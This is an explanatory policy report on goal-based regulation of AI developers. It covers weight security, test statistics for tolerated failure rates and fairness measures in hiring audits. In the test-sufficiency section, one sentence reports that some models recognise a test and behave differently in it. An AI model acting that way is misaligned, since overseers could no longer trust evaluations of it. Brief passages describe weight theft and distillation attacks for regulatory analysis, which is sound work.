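# Goal-based regulation of AI developers with auditable records of compliance

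## What goal-based regulation is

In goal-based regulation, a public authority sets the results that companies must achieve and lets each company choose how to achieve them. Some writers call it outcome-based or principle-based regulation. For artificial intelligence, the authority sets goals in safety, security and non-discrimination for the companies that build AI models, and each company decides on its own tests, safeguards and staffing. Each company also keeps a compliance record of dated documents and data that show what it decided, on what evidence, and what happened afterwards. An outsider can check the record, and the authority can act on what the outsider finds.

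### One concern, four requirements

One concern, the theft of AI models, helps show how goal-based regulation differs from other kinds. Training a model produces its weights, a very large file of numbers that encodes what the model can do. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 security and AI experts on how to protect weights. Its report (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the file avoids that expense. RAND estimated that the thief could then run such a model for less than half a cent per 750 words or so, without the original company's restrictions and monitoring. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked and could no longer be contained.

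A legislature trying to prevent such thefts could write the duty in four ways. The wordings here are illustrative, but the controls and the kind of attacker come from RAND's lists.

- *Prescriptive rule:* a developer must keep weights only on servers and never on staff laptops, encrypt them whenever they move, and give a hardware security key to everyone with access.
- *Performance standard:* a developer's defences must hold for eight weeks against an independent team with the skills, money and inside knowledge of a criminal hacking group.
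- *Management-based requirement:* a developer must work out who might steal its weights and how, write a plan to reduce those risks, follow the plan, and keep evidence of having done so.
- *Broad principle:* a developer must keep its weights secure.

A prescriptive rule specifies the exact step to take. An inspector can check compliance quickly and the developer knows what is required, but the regulator has to know what works, which sometimes nobody knows. RAND's experts largely agreed on the basic controls that stop opportunistic hackers, but disagreed much more about how to stop stronger attackers. Some insisted that model weights cannot be secure unless the company limits access to a few dozen people at most, while others saw no need for that. A regulator that wrote such a limit into law would have to decide which experts were right, and then keep the number up to date.

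Under a performance standard, the law sets a measurable result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. The authority still has to define and measure that result, which can be as hard as finding the method. RAND sorted defences into five security levels by the attacks each would probably stop, from trivial attempts to top-priority operations by the most capable states. Using these levels as performance standards would be difficult, because a failed mock attack shows only that one team failed on one occasion, and no commercial team can imitate a state intelligence service with confidence. RAND also judged the highest level unattainable in 2024, so no developer could have complied with a law that required it. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Cary Coglianese doubts that regulators will often be able to write clear, checkable performance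 tests for algorithms. Even for safety, he points out, someone has to decide how safe is safe enough.

A management-based requirement obliges a firm to analyse its own risks, plan against them, carry out the plan and document the work. Regulators use such requirements for food safety and for the security of chemical plants, where the hazards differ from site to site. The authority needs less knowledge than under either of the previous types, which is much of the appeal for AI. *Leashes, not guardrails*, by Coglianese and Crum, makes the case at greater length. Coglianese also concedes that the main danger is the process decaying over the years into rote paperwork. An authority that relies on plans must be able to judge their quality, whatever their length.

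The broad principle leaves the most open to interpretation. The developer has to guess what "secure" demands and bears the risk of guessing wrong. The authority or a court settles the meaning afterwards, case by case, which takes staff time and argument. In return, a principle goes out of date slowly. Legislatures can also mix the types. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats principles and rules as the two ends of a scale on which each duty can have its own place.

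A narrower wording can quickly become outdated. In September 2026, US security agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. The firms used distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers and requires no stolen file. A developer could have obeyed the prescriptive rule above and withstood the eight-week mock attack, yet still lost part of what both were meant to protect. The broad principle as worded would not have covered this loss either, because it concerns weights. Know-how poses a similar problem. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can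 be enough to reveal some of them. A goal of protecting the model's capabilities, by whatever route an outsider might obtain them, would cover stolen weights, distillation and leaked know-how.

Performance standards and broad principles are both goal-based because they bind a developer to a result. A management-based requirement alone is not, since a developer could diligently follow a process aimed at a weak target. In goal-based regulation with auditable records, the law states the goal, and a management-based duty requires the developer to keep evidence of how it pursued that goal.

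### Who and what the duties cover

The company that trains a model is its developer. A deployer adapts the trained model for a particular service, such as a bank's help line or a tool for sorting job applications. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use the terms this way in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They warn that the EU's AI Act instead calls the developer the "provider" and uses "deployer" for the organisation that puts the finished system to use.

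Developers and deployers also know different things. Developers know their model's limits and typical failures but not what customers will do with it. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm would occur, but they are often smaller and less technically able. The duty to protect the model's weights naturally falls on the developer, which holds them. A duty to avoid discrimination in hiring is harder to assign because the developer never sees the applicants.

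The division matters most for general-purpose models, which can write code, summarise documents, draft letters and do so much else that no developer can list their uses in advance. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models. Laws define the group differently, often by the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, had one of 10<sup>26</sup>. Schuett and colleagues point out that computation is only a stand-in for capability, which is itself only a stand-in for risk. An authority can therefore use a threshold to decide which developers to look at more closely, but for little else.

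A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can find and exploit flaws in other people's software. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for, what results trigger safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one in 2023. A framework might commit the developer to tighten security around a model's weights once an evaluation shows that the model could do serious damage if misused.

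### The five parts

The full model consists of a goal, the developer's choice of method, a record, an audit, and enforcement. Each depends on the others, as the example of stolen weights shows.

If no outside body sets the goal, the developer picks its own. It might plan to guard only against casual hackers, follow that plan fully, and have records showing perfect compliance even though its security is inadequate. If the authority sets the goal but also dictates the method, then the authority, rather than the developer, has to know what works, and a developer that discovers a better defence must wait for someone to amend the rule.

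Records matter because theft is rare. A year without a theft is weak evidence that the defences were good, since it may be that nobody tried to steal anything. The authority therefore has to examine what the developer did, using evidence such as access logs, the results of mock attacks, or a memo in which a manager declined to pay for a safeguard. Without records made at the time, nobody can establish after a theft whether the company was careless or unlucky. Some industries arrange this material as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

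The record is only the company's own account of itself until an outsider audits it. An auditor can check whether the company did what its plan promised, but judging whether the plan was good enough takes a different kind of expertise. Finding that half the engineering staff can copy the model's weights achieves little if the company can carry on as before, so the authority needs the power to order a repair, impose a penalty and, in a grave case, halt the activity.

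### Origins in British factory law

The approach is half a century older than today's AI models. In 1970 the British government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review safety at work. Work accidents were killing about 1,000 people a year and injuring about half a million. The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), blamed apathy above all and argued that the law encouraged it. Nine groups of statutes had nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations under them, including rules from 1903 on cutting files by hand and rules from 1921 for a lead-making process that industry had abandoned. A new regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one had taken fifteen.

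Worse, the rules did not cover most of what was hurting people. Everyday accidents, such as falls and badly handled loads, made up about four-fifths of reported factory accidents, and perhaps one in six of these everyday accidents involved a breach of a specific regulation. When factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months in 1966, they attributed 50 of 270 accidents to clear breaches. More inspection was hardly a solution. In the House of Lords debate in Hansard's *Safety and health at work*, a speaker repeated the Chief Inspector of Factories' remark that he had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, or about 310 factories each.

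The committee proposed limiting regulations to objectives wherever practicable, and putting the methods in separate codes that experts could revise easily. Britain's asbestos regulations of 1969 already worked like this. They required employers to keep dust from endangering workers' health, and the inspectorate published a technical note with the figures it would apply. The committee's proposed codes would not bind anyone by themselves, but inspectors could take them into account when ordering an employer to make improvements.

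The committee's rhetoric goes further than its evidence, which shows that detailed rules failed to reach most accidents but not that a general duty would have reached them. Some detailed rules had also done very well. After regulations on power presses in 1965, accidents at those machines fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971, and the committee accepted this as strong evidence, if not proof, that the rules had worked. The committee's factors for choosing between a regulation and a code included whether the problem and its remedy could be described precisely and were unlikely to change. By that test, a prescriptive rule might suit the encryption of model weights in transit today but would not suit defence against a hostile state.

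*Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) recounts that the Trades Union Congress rejected replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care, and that the committee quickly set aside the congress's call for more inspectors and higher fines. The congress still came to support the report as an advance on the old system. Robens was also an awkward choice of chairman, because an official tribunal had severely criticised both him and his Coal Board over the Aberfan disaster of 1966.

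Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974. Section 2(1) requires every employer to protect the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and according to a UK Parliament briefing the main practical requirement is to assess the risks. The Act therefore combines a broad principle with a management-based duty. It has lasted, and many other countries have adapted it. However, the UK Government's *Reclaiming health* review, by Ragnar Löfstedt, found general confusion about what "reasonably practicable" meant, despite overwhelming support for the phrase among respondents. Many small businesses struggled to interpret it. Frontier developers can afford lawyers and security engineers to work out a vague duty, but a small deployer may have much the same difficulty as those businesses.

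### Self-regulation, licensing and liability

Goal-based regulation is legally binding, though Robens wanted "a more effectively self-regulating system". A company that regulates itself voluntarily sets its own goals and may loosen or drop them when they become expensive, whereas Robens's employers had a legal duty that an inspector could order them to meet. The safety frameworks of 2023 began as voluntary commitments, and a legislature can build on them by requiring developers to publish a framework, follow it, and show that it meets a public goal. Voluntary technical standards can serve as evidence of good practice, like the codes in Robens's scheme, and a developer may depart from them if it has something better.

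A company that needs a licence may not begin until the authority agrees, whereas under a goal-based duty alone it may begin at once and answer for the result. Licensing gives the authority a chance to prevent the harm, but the authority must judge early, when it knows least. Britain already licensed nuclear installations at the time of the Robens committee, which wanted powers to license the storage and use of dangerous substances alongside the general duties. An AI law could also combine licensing with goal-based duties. Developers above some threshold could train a model only after an auditor had accepted their plan for securing the weights, but the developers would decide what the plan contained.

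Liability applies after someone has been hurt. Some lawyers told the Robens committee that a general statutory duty would merely restate what the common law already required of employers. The committee replied that few laymen knew the common law, and it wanted inspectors to have a broad mandate to look at the whole workplace. Inspectors can step in before anyone is injured. This difference could be large for stolen model weights, since the harm might come years later, from a thief nobody has identified, to people with no connection to the developer.

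The two still fit together, because courts ask about precautions. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a machine that fails depends on which risks were foreseeable and what the responsible party did about them, and a compliance record contains evidence on both. A memo may help or hurt the developer in court, depending on whether it shows a careful decision or an ignored warning. This gives a nervous company a reason to write less down unless the law also requires it to keep the record.

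## Writing safety and security goals that can be checked

Before an authority can hold a developer to a safety goal, someone has to decide which harm the developer must prevent, which system and conditions of use the goal covers, how much risk is tolerable, and how confident the developer must be that the real risk is within that limit. If the legislature leaves any of these open, the developer or an auditor will decide it, or a judge will after an accident.

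Schuett and colleagues give "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a high-level principle, but it leaves all four undefined. "Safe" might refer to preventing a wrong dose of medicine or an epidemic started with a model's help. "Systems" might mean models alone, chatbots with filters around them, or agents that can send emails and spend money, and the same model could be harmless in a chatbot and dangerous in an agent. Read literally, the principle allows no risk at all, which no developer could achieve. It also sets no standard of proof, so a developer that ran ten tests could make the same claim as one that ran ten million. Schuett and colleagues would have regulators start with principles, watch closely how developers comply, and probably move towards specific rules over time.

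A checkable goal might require that a released chatbot recommend a dangerous dose in at most one in a thousand answers to the public's questions about medicines, and that the developer show this with 95% confidence. People could still argue about what counts as dangerous, and one in a thousand may be far too many, but the goal would be specific and an outsider could repeat the test.

Developers' own policies mostly don't do this. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they usually use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger safeguards, as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. A threshold specifies when to add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. Many developers also report marginal risk, which is how much a model changes risk relative to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. A developer that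 compares each model with its competitors' latest models could report a small increase every time while the total risk kept growing.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 10% on whether it states its risk tolerance at least partly in probabilities. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not set an acceptable probability for that harm.

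The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI leaves the same choice to developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, which reproduces the code, companies that sign commit to specifying their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to describe and justify those criteria. The security commitment works the same way, since the developer must keep the risk of model theft "acceptable". An authority can check whether the justification makes sense, but it still judges the developer by criteria the developer set.

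### "Reasonable" and "as low as reasonably practicable"

Legislatures often use a qualifier where a number would be hard to agree on. Under a duty to take "reasonable" care, a court compares the company with a sensible company in its position, usually after something has gone wrong. British safety law has a stricter phrase, "as low as reasonably practicable", which includes a cost test.

The "reasonably practicable" test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* recounts that a section of underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed on a Mr Edwards, and that his widow sued the Board, which argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless it could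 prove that this was not reasonably practicable, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a British legal-advice charity. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner had a defence only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a safeguard costs £2 million a year and prevents harm worth £1 million. A company weighing costs and benefits equally would reject it, but under the Edwards test the company may well have to pay for it, because a ratio of two to one is hard to call grossly disproportionate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for where gross disproportion begins, but it holds that the higher the risk, the further costs can exceed benefits before the disproportion is gross.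 It also holds that the judgement should give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. The cost of a safeguard includes lost productivity, such as a machine running more slowly, minus any savings the safeguard brings. Whether the company can afford the safeguard is irrelevant.

The test has less legal authority behind it than its fame suggests. SHP, a trade magazine for safety professionals, notes that Edwards was a civil injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the 1974 Act. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance and that its pages set out its own interpretation of the law.

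For AI, the larger difficulty is the lack of information for weighing risk against cost. HSE's inspectors seldom calculate this balance themselves. HSE says that probably most of their judgements compare what a company does with established good practice, which already reflects someone's earlier weighing of risk and cost. Frontier developers have little such practice to draw on, and nobody knows how large the gravest risks are. Still, the test would give an authority a useful basis for asking a developer what else it could have done and why it didn't. HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that all its competitors skipped the same safeguard.

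However, the cost test sets no upper limit on risk. If every remaining safeguard is grossly expensive, a developer may have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and still leave more than the public would accept. A legislature that wants an upper limit has to set one separately.

### A tolerated failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose such a ceiling and a way to check it. They model it on aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. The authority first publicly sets a tolerated failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies, such as how much glare or lens damage a car's camera must handle. The developer then runs a statistical procedure that gives an upper limit on the system's failure rate. The system passes if this limit is no higher than the tolerated probability.

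The procedure needs no access to the inside of the model. For a car that must brake for pedestrians, it works roughly as follows:

1. The developer takes a photograph in which the network correctly recognises a pedestrian, and makes many copies with random glare, scratches or noise.
2. For each copy, the developer records how confident the network is in its strongest wrong answer.
3. If those scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment, the curve gives an estimate of how often a wrong answer would win.
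4. The developer repeats this for a random set of photographs, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error.

The bell curve lets the developer estimate failures too rare to turn up among the copies. It is also the most worrying part of the method, because a curve that fits the ordinary scores well may fit the extreme ones badly, and the failures are at the extremes. In one comparison on a language model, Levy and Perl report estimates within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures. That is impressive for a model that is right about 94% of the time, but an error of nearly two in a thousand is too large to verify a tolerance of one in a million.

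Levy and Perl's certificate would not cover malicious attacks, fairness (the subject of the next section), explainability, or any input outside the agreed conditions. Language models are particularly hard to certify because their scores often don't follow a bell curve when someone introduces typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The developer can narrow the conditions until the scores fit the curve, or count every possible case, which is impractical for a large model. Random sampling can also miss a narrow but catastrophic fault, so an unsafe system could be certified. The braking system is an illustration, and nobody has yet certified a real product this way.

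The first stage may be more useful to AI regulation than the second. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, where society accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility. They insist that the authority must choose the tolerated probability before testing starts, whereas under the EU's code the developer chooses it. An authority could adopt only the first stage and accept other evidence in place of the second.

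### How many tests are enough

The simplest such evidence is a long run of tests without a failure. If a system fails at a rate *d*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, the developer needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *d*)

If the tolerated failure rate is one in a thousand, a system must pass 2,995 tests in a row. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a one in twenty chance of passing them all.

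| Tolerated failure rate | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The medicines goal is therefore easy to test. A single dangerous answer would raise the requirement to about 4,740 tests in all, and a developer that fixed the fault should start again because the system would have changed. But if the chatbot answers a million questions about medicines a day, a rate of one in a thousand allows a thousand dangerous answers daily. Tightening the goal to one in a million would reduce that to one a day but require about 3 million clean tests. At a minute per answer, a human marker would need 50,000 hours to read them. Software could mark the answers instead, but if it missed half of the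 dangerous ones, the chatbot would appear twice as safe as it was.

Levy and Perl's own margin for sampling error is much more demanding. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. A margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion photographs. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could make developers abandon models that are safe enough.

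Counting incidents does not work for catastrophes. Suppose an authority tolerates a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that a model helps to cause a disaster. By the same formula, the developer would need 2,995 years without a disaster to show that it met this limit. Three years without one would rule out only an annual chance above 63%. The developer can instead break the disaster into steps and estimate the chance of each: someone attempts an attack, the model helps, the help makes the difference, and nobody stops the attacker in time. Tests can give some evidence of whether the model helps, but the other estimates depend largely on expert judgement, and multiplying them together does not make them more reliable. An authority can still demand a figure and the reasoning behind it, but it should not treat the figure as a measurement. HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely,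 high-consequence events.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another. Three thousand rewordings of one question are much closer to one test than to three thousand. Questions typed in tidy English also reveal little about how a model behaves when users write in other languages, paste in long documents or connect it to other software. Levy and Perl cite a finding that leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after minor changes of wording or format that didn't alter the meaning. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. A developer whose 2,995 clean results came from conditions unlike real use can't claim 95% confidence about how the model will behave in real use.

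### Security against an adversary who adapts

Random tests estimate how often ordinary users will run into a fault, but an attacker searches for the fault and can then use it repeatedly. A chatbot that fails on one prompt in 10 million would probably pass a test that allows one failure in a million, yet it would fail every time for an attacker who knew that prompt. Levy and Perl's method, like aviation's, treats failures as random events, so they exclude malicious attacks.

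Attackers can also keep trying. In its work on model weights, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed and warned that the overall chance rises with the number of attempts. It said the leading cyber powers can run their standard operations more than 100 times a year. If 100 such operations targeted one developer, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%.

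A security goal can avoid the failure rate by naming the attacker that the defences must withstand. RAND's five security levels do this for weights:

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of defence RAND suggests | Agreement among RAND's experts on the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No number given | High |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | No number given | High |
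| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two | Some dispute over details |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level groups | Four | Deep disagreement |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight | Deep disagreement |

A goal based on these levels would cover most of the four parts. The harm is theft of the weights. The system includes every place where the developer uses the weights, from training to the public service, because an attacker needs to steal only one forgotten, poorly protected copy. The tier of attacker takes the place of a tolerated failure rate. The levels are weakest on confidence, because RAND requires only that a system can "likely" thwart the attackers at the first four levels, and at SL5 only that someone could plausibly claim it would thwart most of them.

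RAND lists minimum measures for each security level but advises against treating the lists as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Some of its experts thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a matching set of levels for know-how and describes them as "conditional rather than prescriptive".

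A private developer may be unable to meet the most demanding security goal, SL5, on its own. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe the top tier of attacker as about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and they leave open whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only government has the necessary powers, such as counterintelligence support against infiltrators. If that is right, the legislature would have to provide a government service alongside any SL5 duty, or forbid developers to hold models that need that level of protection.

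A duty to withstand a named tier of attacker, such as criminal syndicates, becomes stricter as those attackers improve, without any amendment to the law. But a developer that met the goal last year may fail it today without having changed anything, so the law also has to require developers to keep checking that they meet it.

Vehicle makers already have a duty of this kind under UN Regulation No. 155 (R155), which covers the cybersecurity of cars and other vehicles. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the manufacturer to assess the risks to each type of vehicle exhaustively, including every threat on an annexed list. Those threats range from staff abusing their access to company servers to criminals tampering with software updates. The manufacturer must then adopt "proportionate" protections and carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests,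 but the text doesn't specify a failure rate or a tier of attacker. The approval authority checks the documents, tests a sample vehicle with a focus on the highest risks, and must refuse approval if the manufacturer has skipped any of this work.

After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks, including on vehicles already on the road, and must confirm to the authority at least once a year that its protections still work. If they do not, the authority can order a remedy. The certificate for the manufacturer's security management lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner. The principle of continuing duties after approval applies easily to model weights too, though yearly confirmation may be too infrequent.

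R155 is largely what this report calls a management-based requirement, and the word "proportionate" doesn't specify how much risk is tolerable, so two authorities could approve very different levels of protection. To address this, the regulation requires each authority to share its assessment methods with the other authorities at least 14 days before it first grants an approval, in enough detail for them to understand the minimum performance levels it has adopted. The other authorities can object, and if the disagreement persists, a UN working party settles a common interpretation. Italy set out its approach in the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), a document of "methods and criteria" with separate procedures for certifying the manufacturer and approving the vehicle.

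An AI authority could do the same. The law might require proportionate protection of model weights, and the authority could announce in advance which tier of attacker each class of model must be protected against and what evidence it would accept. It could revise the announcement as attackers improved, and developers would not have to guess what "proportionate" meant.

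## Non-discrimination as a regulatory goal

A non-discrimination goal leaves open all the questions that a vague safety goal does. People also disagree about what discrimination is, and a system that satisfies one reasonable definition will often violate another.

Illinois has enacted something close to the bare goal. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer that uses a tool to rank job applicants cannot determine from the words "discriminatory use" alone how to compare men with women, at which stage of hiring to compare them, how large a gap is tolerable, or how many applicants it needs for reliable figures.

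### Treatment and impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A hiring tool that took points off for being a woman would do this. Disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group without sufficient reason. A tool that marks down every applicant with a two-year gap in employment applies the same rule to everyone, but it will reject more women if more women have taken time off to raise children. The employer can defend such a rule by showing that the job requires it, so a gap in outcomes can support a claim of discrimination but doesn't settle it.

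A developer can't avoid both disparate treatment and disparate impact just by deleting sex from the data. The tool may infer it from other details, and without the data nobody can measure the impact. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that demands for privacy can conflict with demands for less discrimination in this way. An employer also can't fix a disparate impact by giving women a lower pass mark, because US employment law treats separate pass marks by race or sex as discrimination.

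### The four-fifths rule

Statisticians have turned fairness between groups into several measures. For a hiring tool, the main ones are:

- *Selection-rate parity:* the tool selects the same share of each group.
- *Equal error rates:* among applicants who would do the job well, the tool selects the same share of each group (the true-positive rate). Among those who would do it badly, it also selects the same share of each group (the false-positive rate).
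- *Equal predictive value:* among the applicants it selects, the same share of each group would do the job well.

The four-fifths rule, which grew out of US federal employment regulations, is a loose version of selection-rate parity. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. A ratio below 0.80 creates a presumption that disparate impact may be occurring and gives a reason to investigate. Selecting 48 women would have raised the ratio to 0.80. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring tools, describes the rule as a rule of thumb that is not conclusive by itself, though employers have strong reasons to meet it.

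An authority that adopted the rule as its goal would need to amend it in several ways. With 10 applicants of each sex, a tool that selects six men and four women has a ratio of 0.67 and fails, but selecting one more woman raises the ratio to 0.83 and the tool passes. The rule is also lenient when a tool selects nearly everyone. A tool that selects 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.92, although it rejects women five times as often. And if an employer uses three tools in a row, each with a ratio of 0.85, every tool passes but the whole process has a ratio of about 0.61. The authority therefore has to say whether the goal applies to each tool or to the whole hiring process.

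### Why the measures conflict

In 2017 Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that a system generally can't have equal error rates and equal predictive value at once. The exceptions are a system that predicts perfectly and groups with the same base rate, which here means the share of applicants who would do the job well. Chouldechova's version follows from a short formula, in which *p* is the base rate, *PPV* the predictive value, *TPR* the true-positive rate and *FPR* the false-positive rate:

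*FPR* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*) / *PPV* × *TPR*

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true-positive rate, only *p* can differ on the right-hand side, so a different base rate forces a different false-positive rate. Take two groups of 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and set the predictive value and the true-positive rate at 0.8 for both:

| | Group A | Group B |
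|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 500 | 200 |
| Selected from these | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Would do the job badly | 500 | 800 |
| Selected from these | 100 (20%) | 40 (5%) |
| Selected in total | 500 | 200 |
| Share of those selected who would do well | 80% | 80% |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get the job as an unsuitable applicant from group B. The developer could equalise the error rates by selecting 160 unsuitable applicants from group B, but then only half of that group's selected applicants would do the job well. The tool would still fail the four-fifths rule, although its ratio would rise from 0.40 to 0.64. The developer would have to select 500 applicants from group B to equalise the selection rates, and at least 300 of them would do the job badly.

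The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on base rates that are usually open to dispute. An employer's data on who "does the job well" may come from managers' ratings, and if those managers were unfair to group B, group B's true base rate is higher than 20%. The employer also never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can't calculate the true-positive rate from its ordinary records. Selection rates can be calculated without any data on performance, which makes them attractive to a regulator for practical reasons that have little to do with fairness.

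### Who should choose the measure

The case for letting the authority choose the measure is that the choice determines who bears the mistakes. Equal predictive value suits an employer that wants reliable recruits, equal true-positive rates protect qualified applicants, and selection-rate parity gives weight to a whole group's access to work. Choosing among these interests is a political question that engineers have no special standing to answer. A developer that chooses after testing can also pick whichever measure its tool passes. The developer of the tool in the table could advertise the predictive value of 80% for both groups and omit the ratio of 0.40.

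The case for letting the developer choose the measure is that the right one depends on the decision. If a tool flags X-rays for a second look, the most important requirement is that it miss no larger a share of sick patients in one group than in another. Selection-rate parity would be perverse if the disease were more common in one group. No authority can work out the right measure in advance for every use of AI, and Guha and colleagues doubt that technical consensus on such standards exists or is near. A fixed threshold also encourages gaming. *Null Compliance* cites a long line of research showing that a measurement becomes less reliable the more people base decisions on it, especially close to the cut-off.

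The authority is better placed to choose the measure of discrimination for familiar decisions such as hiring and lending, where it knows the stakes and can consult the people affected. For newer uses, a developer could propose a measure and give its reasons, provided that the authority can reject it and the developer commits to it before seeing the results, as with a tolerated failure rate. Either way, the compliance record should include the underlying counts, so that outsiders can calculate other measures.

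Even when a law specifies the measure, it leaves much undecided. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor may also exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the report discloses this.

### New York City's Local Law 144

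New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" their judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios (the 0.70 in the example above) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

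New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and comply fully with the law, though it might still be breaking other discrimination laws. The city relies on publicity and job seekers' choices, rather than a required goal, to push employers towards fairer tools.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for the required audit reports and notices in October and November 2023, as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University's students, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The law was also only a few months old at the time.

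The low numbers don't prove that employers were breaking the law, because a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software in slightly different ways, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and of 26 that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said they were not. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer has no such tool or is ignoring the law. Letting employers decide whether they are covered is a serious defect in any regulation that depends on records, because those with the most to hide can exempt themselves. If employers had to record why a tool falls outside the law, an inspector could at least check their reasons.

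The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, if not most, break the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The employers' incentives would explain this, since the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be evidence in a much larger discrimination case. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but it can't prove that employers suppressed bad results.

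The published audits also had gaps. The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since small samples give erratic ratios. Auditors omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list demographic inclusiveness and unreliable data among the law's problems. They work for a company that sells bias-auditing software, so they stand to gain from more thorough audits, but they also have a lot of experience with this kind of audit.

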